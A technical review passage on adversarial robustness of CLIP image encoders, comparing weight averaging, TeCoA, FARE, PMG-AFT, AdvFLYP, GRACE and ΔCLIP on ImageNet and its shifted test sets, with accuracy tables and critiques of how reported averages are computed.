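$$\theta^{w}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\,\theta^{i},\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i=1$$

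The mixing weights *w*ᵢ can be negative, which moves the soup away from the corresponding model. Croce and colleagues tried 460 combinations, with each mixing weight between −0.4 and 1.4 in steps of 0.2. For each shifted dataset, they tested every combination on 1,000 labelled images and kept the best. They also chose the single soup with the best average accuracy over all the datasets.

In the table, the adversarially trained model is the one from which the soups were made. The ordinary model was trained independently.

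| Test set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Single soup | Soup chosen for each set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.64% | 76.88% | 82.49% | 82.29% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.42% | 64.81% | 71.99% | 71.95% |
| ImageNet-R | 47.94% | 55.76% | 53.84% | 56.39% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.43% | 40.11% | 39.84% | 40.73% |
| ImageNet-A | 28.03% | 12.35% | 34.31% | 38.27% |

The single soup has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the ordinary model, so its advantage on shifted images is nearly all effective robustness. It gains 5.9 points on ImageNet-R, 5.4 on sketches and 6.3 on ImageNet-A, but only 0.6 on ImageNet-V2. It also avoids most of the accuracy loss that adversarial training causes on ordinary photographs.

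The last column uses a soup chosen separately for each dataset, so the model differs from row to row. This helps most on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. On ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 it does slightly worse than the single soup, which is possible because an accuracy near 82% estimated from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

Fewer images may be enough to choose a soup. Croce and colleagues repeated the selection 50 times with random samples of 10 to 500 images, then tested each choice on 500 others. With more than about 100 images, the selected soups were consistently accurate. This method still needs some labelled images from the new distribution, which ordinary tests of natural robustness do not allow. Even the single soup was chosen using images from the shifted sets.

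The best mixtures fit the earlier finding that adversarial training helps with renditions but harms accuracy on difficult photographs. The model fine-tuned on clean images had a weight of 0.8 or 1 in the best mixtures for ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. The model trained against max-norm attacks contributed most on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. For test images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the clean model had a weight of −0.4 in the best mixtures, and accuracy in recognising the shape rose from 59.45% to 67.03%. Croce and colleagues suggest that moving away from the clean model reduces reliance on texture.

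#### Results under attack

The table reports accuracy on clean images, so it doesn't show how well the single soup resists attacks. Croce and colleagues tested resistance mainly with simpler mixtures. On ImageNet, they averaged the model trained against max-norm attacks with a copy fine-tuned on clean images, and found that they could easily control the balance between clean and adversarial accuracy by changing the mixing weight. This is the closest experiment to averaging a hardened CLIP with the original.

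Some mixtures resisted attacks better than the models they combined. When Croce and colleagues mixed the max-norm model with its L2 copy, accuracy under max-norm attacks on CIFAR-10 was highest with a weight of 0.9 on the max-norm model. On ImageNet, the best weight was above 1, so the best mixture lay beyond the max-norm model, away from its L2 copy.

Averaging worked less well than training against several attacks together. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the model withstood max-norm, L2 and L1 attacks. The best averaged model reached 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for a model trained on whichever of the three attacks gave the highest loss.

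Two differences make it risky to apply these results to CLIP. In the soups, adversarial training improved on the ordinary classifier's accuracy on renditions and sketches. The original CLIP is already more accurate than its hardened versions on almost all shifted sets, so a hardened encoder mainly adds resistance to attack. The order of training is also reversed. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a robust model on clean images, and that copy may have kept some resistance to small perturbations. The original CLIP has no such resistance and is hardened afterwards.

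### Between zero-shot CLIP and a hardened CLIP

For a hardened CLIP, θ₀ would be the original weights and θ₁ the weights after TeCoA, FARE or PMG-AFT. A limited literature search, which included recent work on model merging and task vectors, found no study that reports clean ImageNet accuracy, accuracy on shifted images and adversarial accuracy together for a range of interpolation weights α. A task vector is the difference θ₁ − θ₀, so adding α times this vector to θ₀ is the same as WiSE-FT.

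The paper that introduced TeCoA, *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, instead mainly compares two ways of adapting CLIP with the TeCoA loss. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while visual prompt tuning learns an addition to the input. Fine-tuning worked better than prompt tuning when the loss used text, but worse when it didn't. The headline gain of over 31 points, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets, is the adapted model's improvement over the original CLIP.

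#### The WiSE-FT result from 2026

Chopra and colleagues list WiSE-FT beside TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT, but their WiSE-FT model averages the original CLIP with a model fine-tuned on clean images. For the ViT-B/32, the averaged model has 70.20% accuracy on ImageNet, 63.78% on ImageNet-R and 0% under attack on both. The two models being averaged also have essentially zero adversarial accuracy, so averaging had no robustness to attack to preserve. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if one of them were a hardened encoder such as TeCoA.

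The WiSE-FT result is also unusual on clean images. The averaged model is less accurate on ImageNet-R than the original CLIP (68.83%), whereas the larger model in 2021 improved slightly at α = 0.5. The weight distances suggest an even larger discrepancy. Averaging moves the weights a fraction α of the distance from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Chopra and colleagues report a relative weight change of 0.08 for WiSE-FT and 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning, which implies an α of about 0.2 if both figures involve the same fine-tuned model. Choosing at random between the original and fine-tuned models, with a 20% chance of using the fine-tuned one, would give about 67% accuracy, 3 points more than the averaged model. The discrepancy could arise because the two figures involve models fine-tuned with different settings. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how well averaging can work,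 even for ordinary fine-tuning.

#### A minimum that averaging should beat

Choosing at random between models is also a useful comparison for hardened encoders. Suppose a system uses the original CLIP for a random half of the images and a hardened encoder for the rest. Even if an attacker knows which encoder will process each image, the system's adversarial accuracy is the average of the two models' adversarial accuracies. The next table shows this average, calculated from Chopra and colleagues' results for the ViT-B/32 at 4/255.

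| Hardened model used half the time | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-R, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-R, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 57.9% | 56.7% | 12.2% | 10.5% |
| FARE | 55.4% | 58.3% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 60.8% | 59.6% | 13.4% | 11.1% |

These are calculated baselines, not measurements of averaged encoders. A weight-averaged encoder at α = 0.5 would be useful if it beat the relevant row on both clean and attacked images. Higher clean accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, since using the original CLIP more often would also raise it on all the images in this table.

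#### Why resistance to attack may appear late

There is reason to expect that clean accuracy will recover more easily than adversarial accuracy survives. Assume that averaging weights behaves roughly like averaging outputs. For one image, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the margins by which the original and hardened models favour the correct class over a rival. Let *D*₀ and *D*₁ be the largest reductions in those margins that an attack can cause. A single perturbation can reduce the averaged margin by at most (1 − α)*D*₀ + α*D*₁, so the correct class is certain to stay ahead of that rival if

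$$(1-\alpha)(m_0-D_0)+\alpha(m_1-D_1)>0$$

If the attack fools the original model but not the hardened one, *m*₀ − *D*₀ is negative and *m*₁ − *D*₁ is positive. Solving for α gives

$$\alpha>\frac{D_0-m_0}{(D_0-m_0)+(m_1-D_1)}$$

Suppose both models have a margin of 4 points for the correct class, and an attack can reduce the original model's margin by 9 points and the hardened model's by 3. The margins can then fall to −5 and 1, so the averaged prediction is guaranteed to stay correct under attack only if α exceeds 5/6. With α that high, the encoder may regain little of the original model's accuracy on renditions.

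The numbers are invented, but the ratio of 3 to 1 is plausible. Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacks at 4/255 moved the original model's embeddings about three times as far from their clean positions as the FARE encoder's. The bound is also cautious, because the perturbation that most harms one model may do little to the other, in which case the averaged model could resist the attack at a much lower α. The smooth trade-off that Croce and colleagues found on ImageNet suggests that adversarial accuracy need not vanish as soon as the weights move away from the robust model.

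The distance between the weights doesn't clearly show whether averaging will work either. TeCoA changes the ViT-B/32's weights more than ordinary fine-tuning does (0.47 against 0.38), so for the same curvature, the bound on the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs would be about 1.5 times as large. But TeCoA's loss surface is less sharp, which may make averaging easier.

A model can resist attacks while its weights stay fairly close to those of the original CLIP. Wang and colleagues' PMG-AFT changes the weights by only 0.13 but keeps 26.80% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images. Averaging CLIP with TeCoA at α = 0.28 would move the weights the same distance, but the resulting model may not be as resistant, because PMG-AFT may have moved them in a different direction.

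FARE may be the best candidate for averaging to recover accuracy on natural shifts, because its clean embeddings are already close to the original model's. If outputs change roughly linearly between the original and fine-tuned weights, averaging the two equally would halve the remaining displacement of each clean embedding. That should help clean accuracy, but it is unclear how quickly resistance to attack would fall.

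Testing this would require no new training. Researchers could average an existing hardened encoder with CLIP, varying α in steps of 0.1, and test the 11 resulting models on ImageNet and its five shifted versions. They would have to compute new attacks for each model and choose α on separate validation images. Choosing the best α on the test sets, as in the last column of the 2021 table, would make averaging look better than it is.

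## Training recipes meant to keep both kinds of robustness

Training on ImageNet and training on attacked images each seem to lower CLIP's accuracy on shifted images. Two methods from 2026 each address one of these causes. AdvFLYP, by Xing and colleagues, replaces ImageNet with captioned images from the web. GRACE, by Chopra and colleagues, keeps ImageNet but limits how much the attacked images can change the encoder.

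### AdvFLYP: web images instead of ImageNet

AdvFLYP is short for "adversarially finetune like you pretrain". Xing and colleagues drew one million image-text pairs at random from LAION-400M, which gave them slightly fewer images than ImageNet has. For each batch of *N* = 256 pairs, PGD looks for the perturbations that together raise CLIP's contrastive loss the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty,\dots,\|\delta_N\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{CLIP}}\big(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

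Training then updates the image encoder's weights to lower the same loss, while the text encoder stays frozen. AdvFLYP uses no list of classes in training. TeCoA can attack each image separately, but AdvFLYP has to attack the whole batch together because each image is also a wrong match for the other 255 captions.

Web captions are noisy, and attacks on poorly matched pairs can push embeddings far. The full version of AdvFLYP therefore adds two penalties. The output penalty uses the two KL terms from PMG-AFT, with the batch's captions in place of class names. The feature penalty measures how far the new encoder's embedding of an attacked image is from the original CLIP's embedding of the same attacked image, and from the new encoder's embedding of the clean image.

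Without its feature and output penalties, AdvFLYP averaged 54.27% accuracy on clean images from 14 datasets and 34.94% under AutoAttack. The feature penalty alone raised clean accuracy to 57.50%, and the output penalty alone raised accuracy under attack to 37.40%. Using both gave 55.84% on clean images and 37.74% under attack. Only the version with both penalties has published results on ImageNet's shifted versions. The feature penalty alone might also keep more clean accuracy on those versions than both penalties together.

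The next table gives those results for a ViT-B/32 with a budget of 1/255. The last column compares AdvFLYP's clean accuracy with that of PMG-AFT, which the same team trained on ImageNet.

| Test set | Original CLIP, clean | AdvFLYP, clean | Change in logit gap | AdvFLYP, attacked | Clean difference from PMG-AFT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75% | 52.43% | – | 31.15% | −9.3 |
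| ImageNet-R | 65.10% | 60.40% | +0.10 | 42.45% | +0.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.47% | 37.07% | +0.20 | 25.36% | +0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 33.28% | 22.36% | −0.25 | 10.72% | +0.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.71% | 13.32% | – | 4.04% | +1.0 |

AdvFLYP loses accuracy on every test set. On renditions and sketches, it loses less than its drop on ImageNet would predict, so its effective robustness there seems intact. Calculating effective robustness with a slope of 0.76 instead of 1 shrinks the increases to 0.03 on renditions and 0.12 on sketches, which are better read as no loss than as a gain. On ObjectNet, effective robustness falls with either slope, and on ImageNet-A, AdvFLYP loses more than half of its accuracy.

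#### Reading the gap when ImageNet is not the training set

The logit gap uses ImageNet accuracy as a measure of general ability. This works reasonably well for comparing AdvFLYP with the original CLIP, since neither was trained on ImageNet's labelled training set as such. PMG-AFT was, and this raised its ImageNet accuracy without a matching rise elsewhere. On ImageNet-R, AdvFLYP's logit gap is 0.40 higher than PMG-AFT's, but the two encoders' accuracies on that set differ by less than half a point, so almost all of the difference in the gap comes from their ImageNet accuracies.

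Plain accuracy is therefore the better guide to choosing between these two encoders, but they differ little on it. AdvFLYP averages 33.29% on the four shifted sets and PMG-AFT averages 32.66%. A second training run could plausibly reverse some of the differences on individual sets. Under attack, AdvFLYP is one point more accurate than PMG-AFT on average across the shifted sets but eight points less accurate on ImageNet.

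#### What the web images fix

Fine-tuning on suitable images need not reduce CLIP's accuracy. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 clean (unattacked) image-text pairs from the web, its accuracy barely changed on ImageNet (59.69%) or on average across 14 other datasets (62.14%, against 62.03% originally). Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean ImageNet photographs raised ImageNet accuracy to 67.19% but lowered the average on the other datasets to 60.46%.

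AdvFLYP scored 7.3 points lower on ImageNet and 6.3 points lower on the other datasets than a run trained without attacks. The comparison is rough because the clean run used a tenth of the data and half the learning rate, but the perturbations still probably caused most of AdvFLYP's losses.

The pattern across the shifted sets fits this account. If about 14% of the sampled web images are renditions, such as drawings, the share that Mayilvahanan and colleagues' classifiers found in similar data, AdvFLYP trained on roughly 140,000 of them. ImageNet contains perhaps a tenth as many. An encoder that continues to train on renditions is less likely to lose accuracy on them. But on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of oddly placed objects, AdvFLYP loses 10.9 points, almost as many as PMG-AFT's 11.8, although AdvFLYP trained without a class list. Unfamiliar class names are therefore unlikely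 to explain most of PMG-AFT's loss on ObjectNet.

AdvFLYP also keeps most of its resistance to attack when ImageNet's images replace its web images. Xing and colleagues used a multimodal language model to describe every ImageNet training photograph, then trained on these image-text pairs with the contrastive loss and both penalties. Under AutoAttack, the resulting encoder averaged 36.93% on the 14 datasets, compared with 33.89% for PMG-AFT and 37.74% for AdvFLYP. Training on ImageNet's images alone therefore achieved about four fifths of AdvFLYP's improvement over PMG-AFT.

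The contrastive loss alone is not enough either. When the captions were ImageNet class names in a fixed sentence, it gave 31.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly less than TeCoA's 32.17%. Varied descriptions seem to matter, perhaps because they stop the encoder from pulling all the images of a class towards one point. The results for the captioned photographs cover only attacked images from ImageNet and the 14 datasets, so it is unknown whether varied descriptions also protect clean accuracy on sketches or unusual photographs.

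More data may help. Both clean and adversarial accuracy on the 14 datasets rose steadily as the number of web pairs grew, and one million pairs is a small sample of what is available. With larger batches of 512 or 1,024 pairs, clean accuracy rose but adversarial accuracy fell, possibly because PGD finds weaker attacks when it perturbs so many images jointly.

FARE remains ahead on clean accuracy. In the same comparison, it averaged 59.45% on the 14 clean datasets, 3.6 points more than AdvFLYP, but only 20.97% under AutoAttack.

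### GRACE: low-rank updates and perturbed weights

GRACE trains on ImageNet with labels, like TeCoA. It differs in what it allows to change and in what it asks of the encoder. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only LoRA corrections of rank 64. The loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{GRACE}}=L(\theta;x,y)+\lambda_1\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;\|\Delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\Delta;\,x+\delta,\,y)+\lambda_2L_{\text{GV}}$$

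The first term is cross-entropy on clean images. In the middle term, an attack perturbs both the image (by δ) and the weights (by Δ), and training lowers the loss at the resulting worst point. This term is low only if small changes to the encoder's weights do little harm, so training favours flat regions of the loss. The weight perturbations are also low-rank. GRACE gives the highest rank to the 20% of layers where its estimate of the loss curvature is highest, a schedule that Chopra and colleagues call a rank curriculum.

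The last term, the Gram-volume loss, takes three embeddings of an image, each scaled to length one: the clean image's, the attacked image's, and the one that the encoder produces with perturbed weights. Let *G* be the 3 × 3 matrix of their dot products. Apart from a small constant added for numerical stability,

$$L_{\text{GV}}=\sqrt{|\det G|}$$

This is the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the three embeddings. The volume is near zero when the embeddings almost coincide, which is the intended result. It is also zero whenever they lie in one plane, even if they are far apart, such as at 120 degrees to one another. That extreme case is unlikely because training starts with similar embeddings, but a low volume doesn't guarantee alignment. All three embeddings also come from the encoder being trained, so they can move away from the original CLIP's embeddings together without increasing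 the volume.

#### Results on each shifted set

The table shows GRACE's results for a ViT-B/32 at 4/255. Three columns show the differences, in percentage points, between its clean accuracy and that of other encoders in the same paper.

| Test set | GRACE, clean | Against original CLIP | Against ordinary fine-tuning | Against TeCoA | GRACE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.21% | +10.9 | −0.7 | +21.7 | 25.44% |
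| ImageNet-V2 | 62.60% | +6.1 | −1.2 | +21.5 | 20.51% |
| ImageNet-R | 58.53% | −10.3 | −2.3 | +14.0 | 23.39% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.11% | +0.7 | −1.2 | +16.2 | 17.75% |
| ImageNet-A | 20.02% | −12.7 | −2.5 | +14.9 | 3.32% |

On clean images, GRACE stays within 2.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning on every set, while TeCoA falls 16 to 23 points below it. The two methods are about equally accurate on attacked ImageNet images (25.44% for GRACE and 24.40% for TeCoA). If these figures hold up, GRACE avoids most of the loss of clean accuracy that comes from training with perturbations.

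CLIP still loses robustness to renditions when it is fine-tuned on ImageNet with GRACE. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R is 10 points below the original model's. The logit gap there is +0.24 for the original model, −0.71 after GRACE and −0.65 after ordinary fine-tuning, which ignores attacks. With the ViT-B/16, the gap is −0.79 after GRACE and −0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning. By this measure, GRACE protects robustness to renditions no better than ordinary fine-tuning does.

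The paper's own results also indicate that weaker attacks can't recover the accuracy lost through ImageNet training. Reducing the attack budget in training from 4/255 to 1/255 raised the average accuracy over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch only from 54.41% to 55.20%, still below the original CLIP's 55.58%.

#### How the headline averages are built

The abstract of the paper gives GRACE 57.0% "OOD accuracy" (accuracy outside the training distribution), against 57.4% for the original CLIP. This suggests that robustness to natural shifts has barely changed. The figure is the mean of two averages, one over the three shifted sets and one over eight other datasets such as pets, flowers and satellite images:

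$$\frac{54.41+59.61}{2}=57.01\qquad\qquad\frac{55.58+59.31}{2}\approx57.4$$

On the shifted sets alone, GRACE averages 1.2 points below the original model. In that average, a 6-point gain on ImageNet-V2 partly offsets the main loss, which is 10 points on ImageNet-R. The average also excludes ImageNet-A. When it is included, the four-set average falls from 49.9% for the original model to 45.8% for GRACE.

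The headline figure for attacks, "average adversarial" accuracy, has a similar problem because a quarter of the score comes from clean images, as noted earlier. GRACE scores 22.44% and PMG-AFT 19.57%, but on the three components that involve an attack, GRACE averages 22.4% and PMG-AFT 22.6%. GRACE resists attacks about as well as PMG-AFT and keeps much more clean accuracy.

#### How much comes from low-rank updates

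Restricting the trainable weights also helps simpler methods. Chopra and colleagues trained TeCoA with LoRA and PMG-AFT with visual prompt tuning. In the table, the combined clean average is the mean from the headline, and the adversarial average includes the clean quarter.

| Method | ImageNet, clean | Combined clean average | "Average adversarial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.5% | 38.0% | 17.5% |
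| TeCoA through LoRA | 60.0% | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2% | 43.4% | 19.6% |
| PMG-AFT through prompt tuning | 70.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% |

Adding LoRA to TeCoA closes about a third of its gap to GRACE in clean accuracy and all of the gap in average adversarial accuracy. Adding prompt tuning to PMG-AFT closes about three quarters of its gap to GRACE on ImageNet. Neither version has separate published results for ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A, the sets where GRACE loses most.

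*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) also used low-rank training (LoRA) to harden CLIP, with a few labelled images per class. It reports better resistance to attacks on eight datasets with minimal loss of clean accuracy. The encoder was trained on images from the task it was tested on, which makes accuracy easier to keep than under an unseen distribution shift.

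When Chopra and colleagues restricted GRACE's corrections more tightly, lowering their rank from 64 to 16, the average on the three shifted sets fell from 54.4% to 53.1%. This suggests that staying in a small subspace is not what preserves CLIP's knowledge, because the lower rank should then have preserved more.

The remaining two thirds of the advantage over TeCoA could come from several sources. The paper's ablation adds GRACE's parts one at a time. LoRA training on clean images gives 72.8% on ImageNet and a combined clean average of 55.0%. Adding the weight perturbations with the rank curriculum lowers these to 72.5% and 54.0%, but raises the adversarial average from 8.2% to 22.2%. Adding the Gram-volume loss then raises clean accuracy to GRACE's level.

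Every version in that ablation apparently keeps the cross-entropy loss on clean images, which TeCoA lacks. This loss alone could explain a good part of GRACE's high clean accuracy. Adding only this loss to TeCoA, through LoRA, would test that, but the paper has no such comparison.

One version in the ablation uses the Gram-volume loss without weight perturbations, and its combined clean average rises by 1.5 points. But the loss should have no effect in that version, because with unperturbed weights the third embedding is identical to the clean one and the volume is always zero. Either that version computed perturbed weights just to measure the volume, or the gain has another cause.

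#### Weight perturbations as a stand-in for natural shifts

Chopra and colleagues argue that perturbing a model's weights imitates natural distribution shifts, so resistance to one brings robustness to the other. They found that the average distance between embeddings of ImageNet images and shifted images was 6.61, while the average distance between embeddings before and after a weight perturbation was 6.87. The cosine similarities were also close, at 0.35 and 0.32.

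Two displacements of equal length can point in different directions, so supporting the claim would require comparing them for the same images. The accuracies don't support it either, since GRACE trains against weight perturbations and still loses 10 points on renditions.

### Attacks from the start of pretraining

AdvFLYP and GRACE repair different parts of the damage, and no published encoder combines web images with GRACE's training method. Training on attacked images from scratch avoids fine-tuning but takes more compute. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP model called ΔCLIP this way on DataComp-1B, a web dataset of about a billion image-text pairs. To save compute, they began with small images and two attack steps, and finished with larger images and four steps.

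They also evaluate FARE at 4/255 and OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION-400M without attacks. All figures are clean accuracies except those in the last column, which show accuracy under attack with a budget of 4/255.

| Test set | Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 | FARE, ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 70.8% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
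| ImageNet-V2 | 69.8% | 62.2% | 65.4% | 66.7% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 87.8% | 80.2% | 84.9% | 91.3% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6% | 56.7% | 59.6% | 68.3% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 68.9% | 43.9% | 59.9% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8% | 23.7% | 46.5% | 46.1% | 21.6% |

ΔCLIP is more accurate than the original CLIP on renditions and sketches, and it classifies 81.5% of renditions correctly under attack. Like AdvFLYP, it is less accurate than the original on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but adversarial training may not explain all of that drop. OpenCLIP, which was trained without attacks, scores almost the same as ΔCLIP on ImageNet-A and slightly lower on ObjectNet. The choice of web data can evidently shift ImageNet-A accuracy by more than 20 points.

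ΔCLIP is a larger model than the others in the table and takes larger images as input, and its training captions were partly machine-written. The table doesn't include a matching model trained without attacks, so how much accuracy ΔCLIP lost to adversarial training is unknown. ΔCLIP does show that one encoder can combine high accuracy on renditions with strong resistance to attack. However, Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the compute of ordinary training, whereas FARE needed about 0.2% of the compute originally used to train CLIP.

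### Other recent methods

A limited literature search found no independent replication of AdvFLYP or GRACE. It found several related methods, but most were evaluated on other kinds of tests.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also trains with captions, from the COCO dataset of everyday photographs. Its encoder is slightly less accurate than FARE on clean images. Its average accuracy under attack is higher than that of methods that use class labels, such as TeCoA and PMG-AFT, by about 12 points at 2/255 and 6.5 points at 4/255. Like the captioned ImageNet experiment, this result suggests that descriptions are more useful than class names even when the images are not especially varied.

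CARE combines two existing losses through weight averaging. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, train one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's, and keep a running average of their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{CARE}}\leftarrow\beta\,\theta_{\text{CARE}}+(1-\beta)\big[\gamma\,\theta_{\text{TeCoA}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{FARE}}\big]$$

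Separately trained encoders drift apart, which makes their average unstable. CARE therefore adds one loss that pulls the FARE encoder's clean class scores towards the TeCoA encoder's, and another that pulls the TeCoA encoder's clean embeddings towards the FARE encoder's. Nguyen and colleagues report that the averaged encoder outperforms both of its sources on image classification and downstream tasks. All three encoders start from CLIP's weights, but the contribution of those original weights to the running average fades away during training, so the results don't show how well averaging an adversarially fine-tuned encoder with the original CLIP would work.

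Other methods act when the model classifies an image. *R-TPT* (2025) adjusts the prompts for each test image and reports 47.7% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, compared with 0.1% for unprotected CLIP. It also did best among the compared defences on ImageNet's shifted versions. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) tests a method that uses several altered views of each image and 50 machine-written descriptions of each class. The test datasets include ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The paper's TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE baselines were trained on TinyImageNet, which puts them at a disadvantage on the 800 ImageNet classes that TinyImageNet lacks.

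*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that its R-Adapt methods average 64% to 67% clean accuracy in zero-shot classification, compared with 49% to 56% for the baselines. One version needs no training and matches TeCoA's accuracy under attack (48.4% compared with 48.2%). Defences that don't change CLIP's weights can't erase what it learned about drawings, but their adversarial accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. An attack computed against the encoder alone can miss perturbations that would defeat the encoder and defence together.
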